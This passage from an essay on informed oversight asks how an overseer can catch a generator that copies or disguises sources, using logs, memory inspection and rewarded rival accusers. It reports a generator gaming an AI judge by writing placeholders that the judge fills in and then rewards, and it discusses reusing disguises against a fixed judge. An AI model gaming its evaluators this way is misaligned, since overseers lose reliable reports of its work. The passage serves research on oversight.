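Even this simpler judge was open to manipulation. The generator learned to write placeholders, such as "... the answer part ...", instead of ideas. The judge had the real paper in front of it, filled in the missing idea itself, and then found that the idea matched. Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 sets of instructions for the judge. They tested their designs on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled:

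| Judge | Share of its rewards that were correct |
|---|---|
| One model, one call | 85% |
| Reduced version with one analyst | 90.6% |
| Two analysts who debate, and an evaluator | 100% |

The perfect score applies to a fixed set of 177 examples from several training runs. A generator that trains longer against the final judge may find a trick that none of them contains.

### Does the overseer need everything the generator knows?

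In the oracle model, B can't expose the cheat because it lacks one 160-bit string, r. If A revealed r, B could do so with a single question, however little else it knew. B therefore needs only a pointer to the source, which is far less than everything A knows.

For example, a referee who receives only the adapted proof about paper Möbius bands needs to know the literature to suspect borrowing. One who also receives Schwartz's paper can spot the shared labels and terms, even if she couldn't have proved the theorem herself. Subtler borrowing takes more expertise to recognise, but comparing two texts is still far easier than searching a whole literature.

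A generator that benefits from copying won't volunteer the pointer, but B could get it from an independently kept log of what A retrieved. In the oracle model, an honest A's log lists about a million questions and a cheating A's log lists one, so B can tell them apart without comparing strings. In the library, B would have to read only the books that A opened. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* also suggests inspecting random places in A's memory. If copying leaves a recognisable trace in one place out of a thousand, B has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it with each look. But B has to know what such a trace looks like, so B still has to understand A in part.

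The Arbital commenter asks how an overseer can bring out the arguments against a work, given that A has no reason to supply them. B could instead get them from a rival, by rewarding it for each source it names that holds up. B must also penalize bad accusations, or the rival will name any book on the same subject. If the rival gains 1 when B accepts a source and loses 3 when B rejects it, it can expect to gain from an accusation only if it thinks the probability that B will accept is above 75 per cent.

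After finding the tenth disguise, A can keep using it against a fixed judge. But a rival that is also learning gets the most reward for detecting the disguise A uses most, so it has a reason to look for that one.

Adding more rivals helps only if they have different weaknesses. Ten copies of one model may all miss the same source. Bowkis and colleagues warn about such correlated failures in AI research, where systems share parameters, training methods and data. They also point out that dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones, as debates between AI systems do, can leave a human with judgements that are still hard. Here, B would still have to decide whether two similar works share a source or one derives from the other.

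A rival can't help B in the oracle model, because it would have to search the same 2¹⁶⁰ strings. It does better in a library, where copies keep some of the source's content and a search can use it to find the source, but how much better is unknown. The analysts in Salimi and colleagues' experiment argued about a paper they already had, so their success doesn't show that a rival could find such a paper.

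Christiano's demand that an overseer know everything the model knows may be too weak for memorised text, even though pointers, logs and rivals make it look stronger than necessary for plagiarism in general. A model can reproduce a passage from training without knowing which document it came from, much as George Harrison apparently reused the tune of "He's So Fine" without realising it. An overseer with only the model's knowledge would find the passage familiar but be unable to name the source. To stop rewarding that kind of copying, the overseer needs something the model may lack, such as the training documents and a way to search them.
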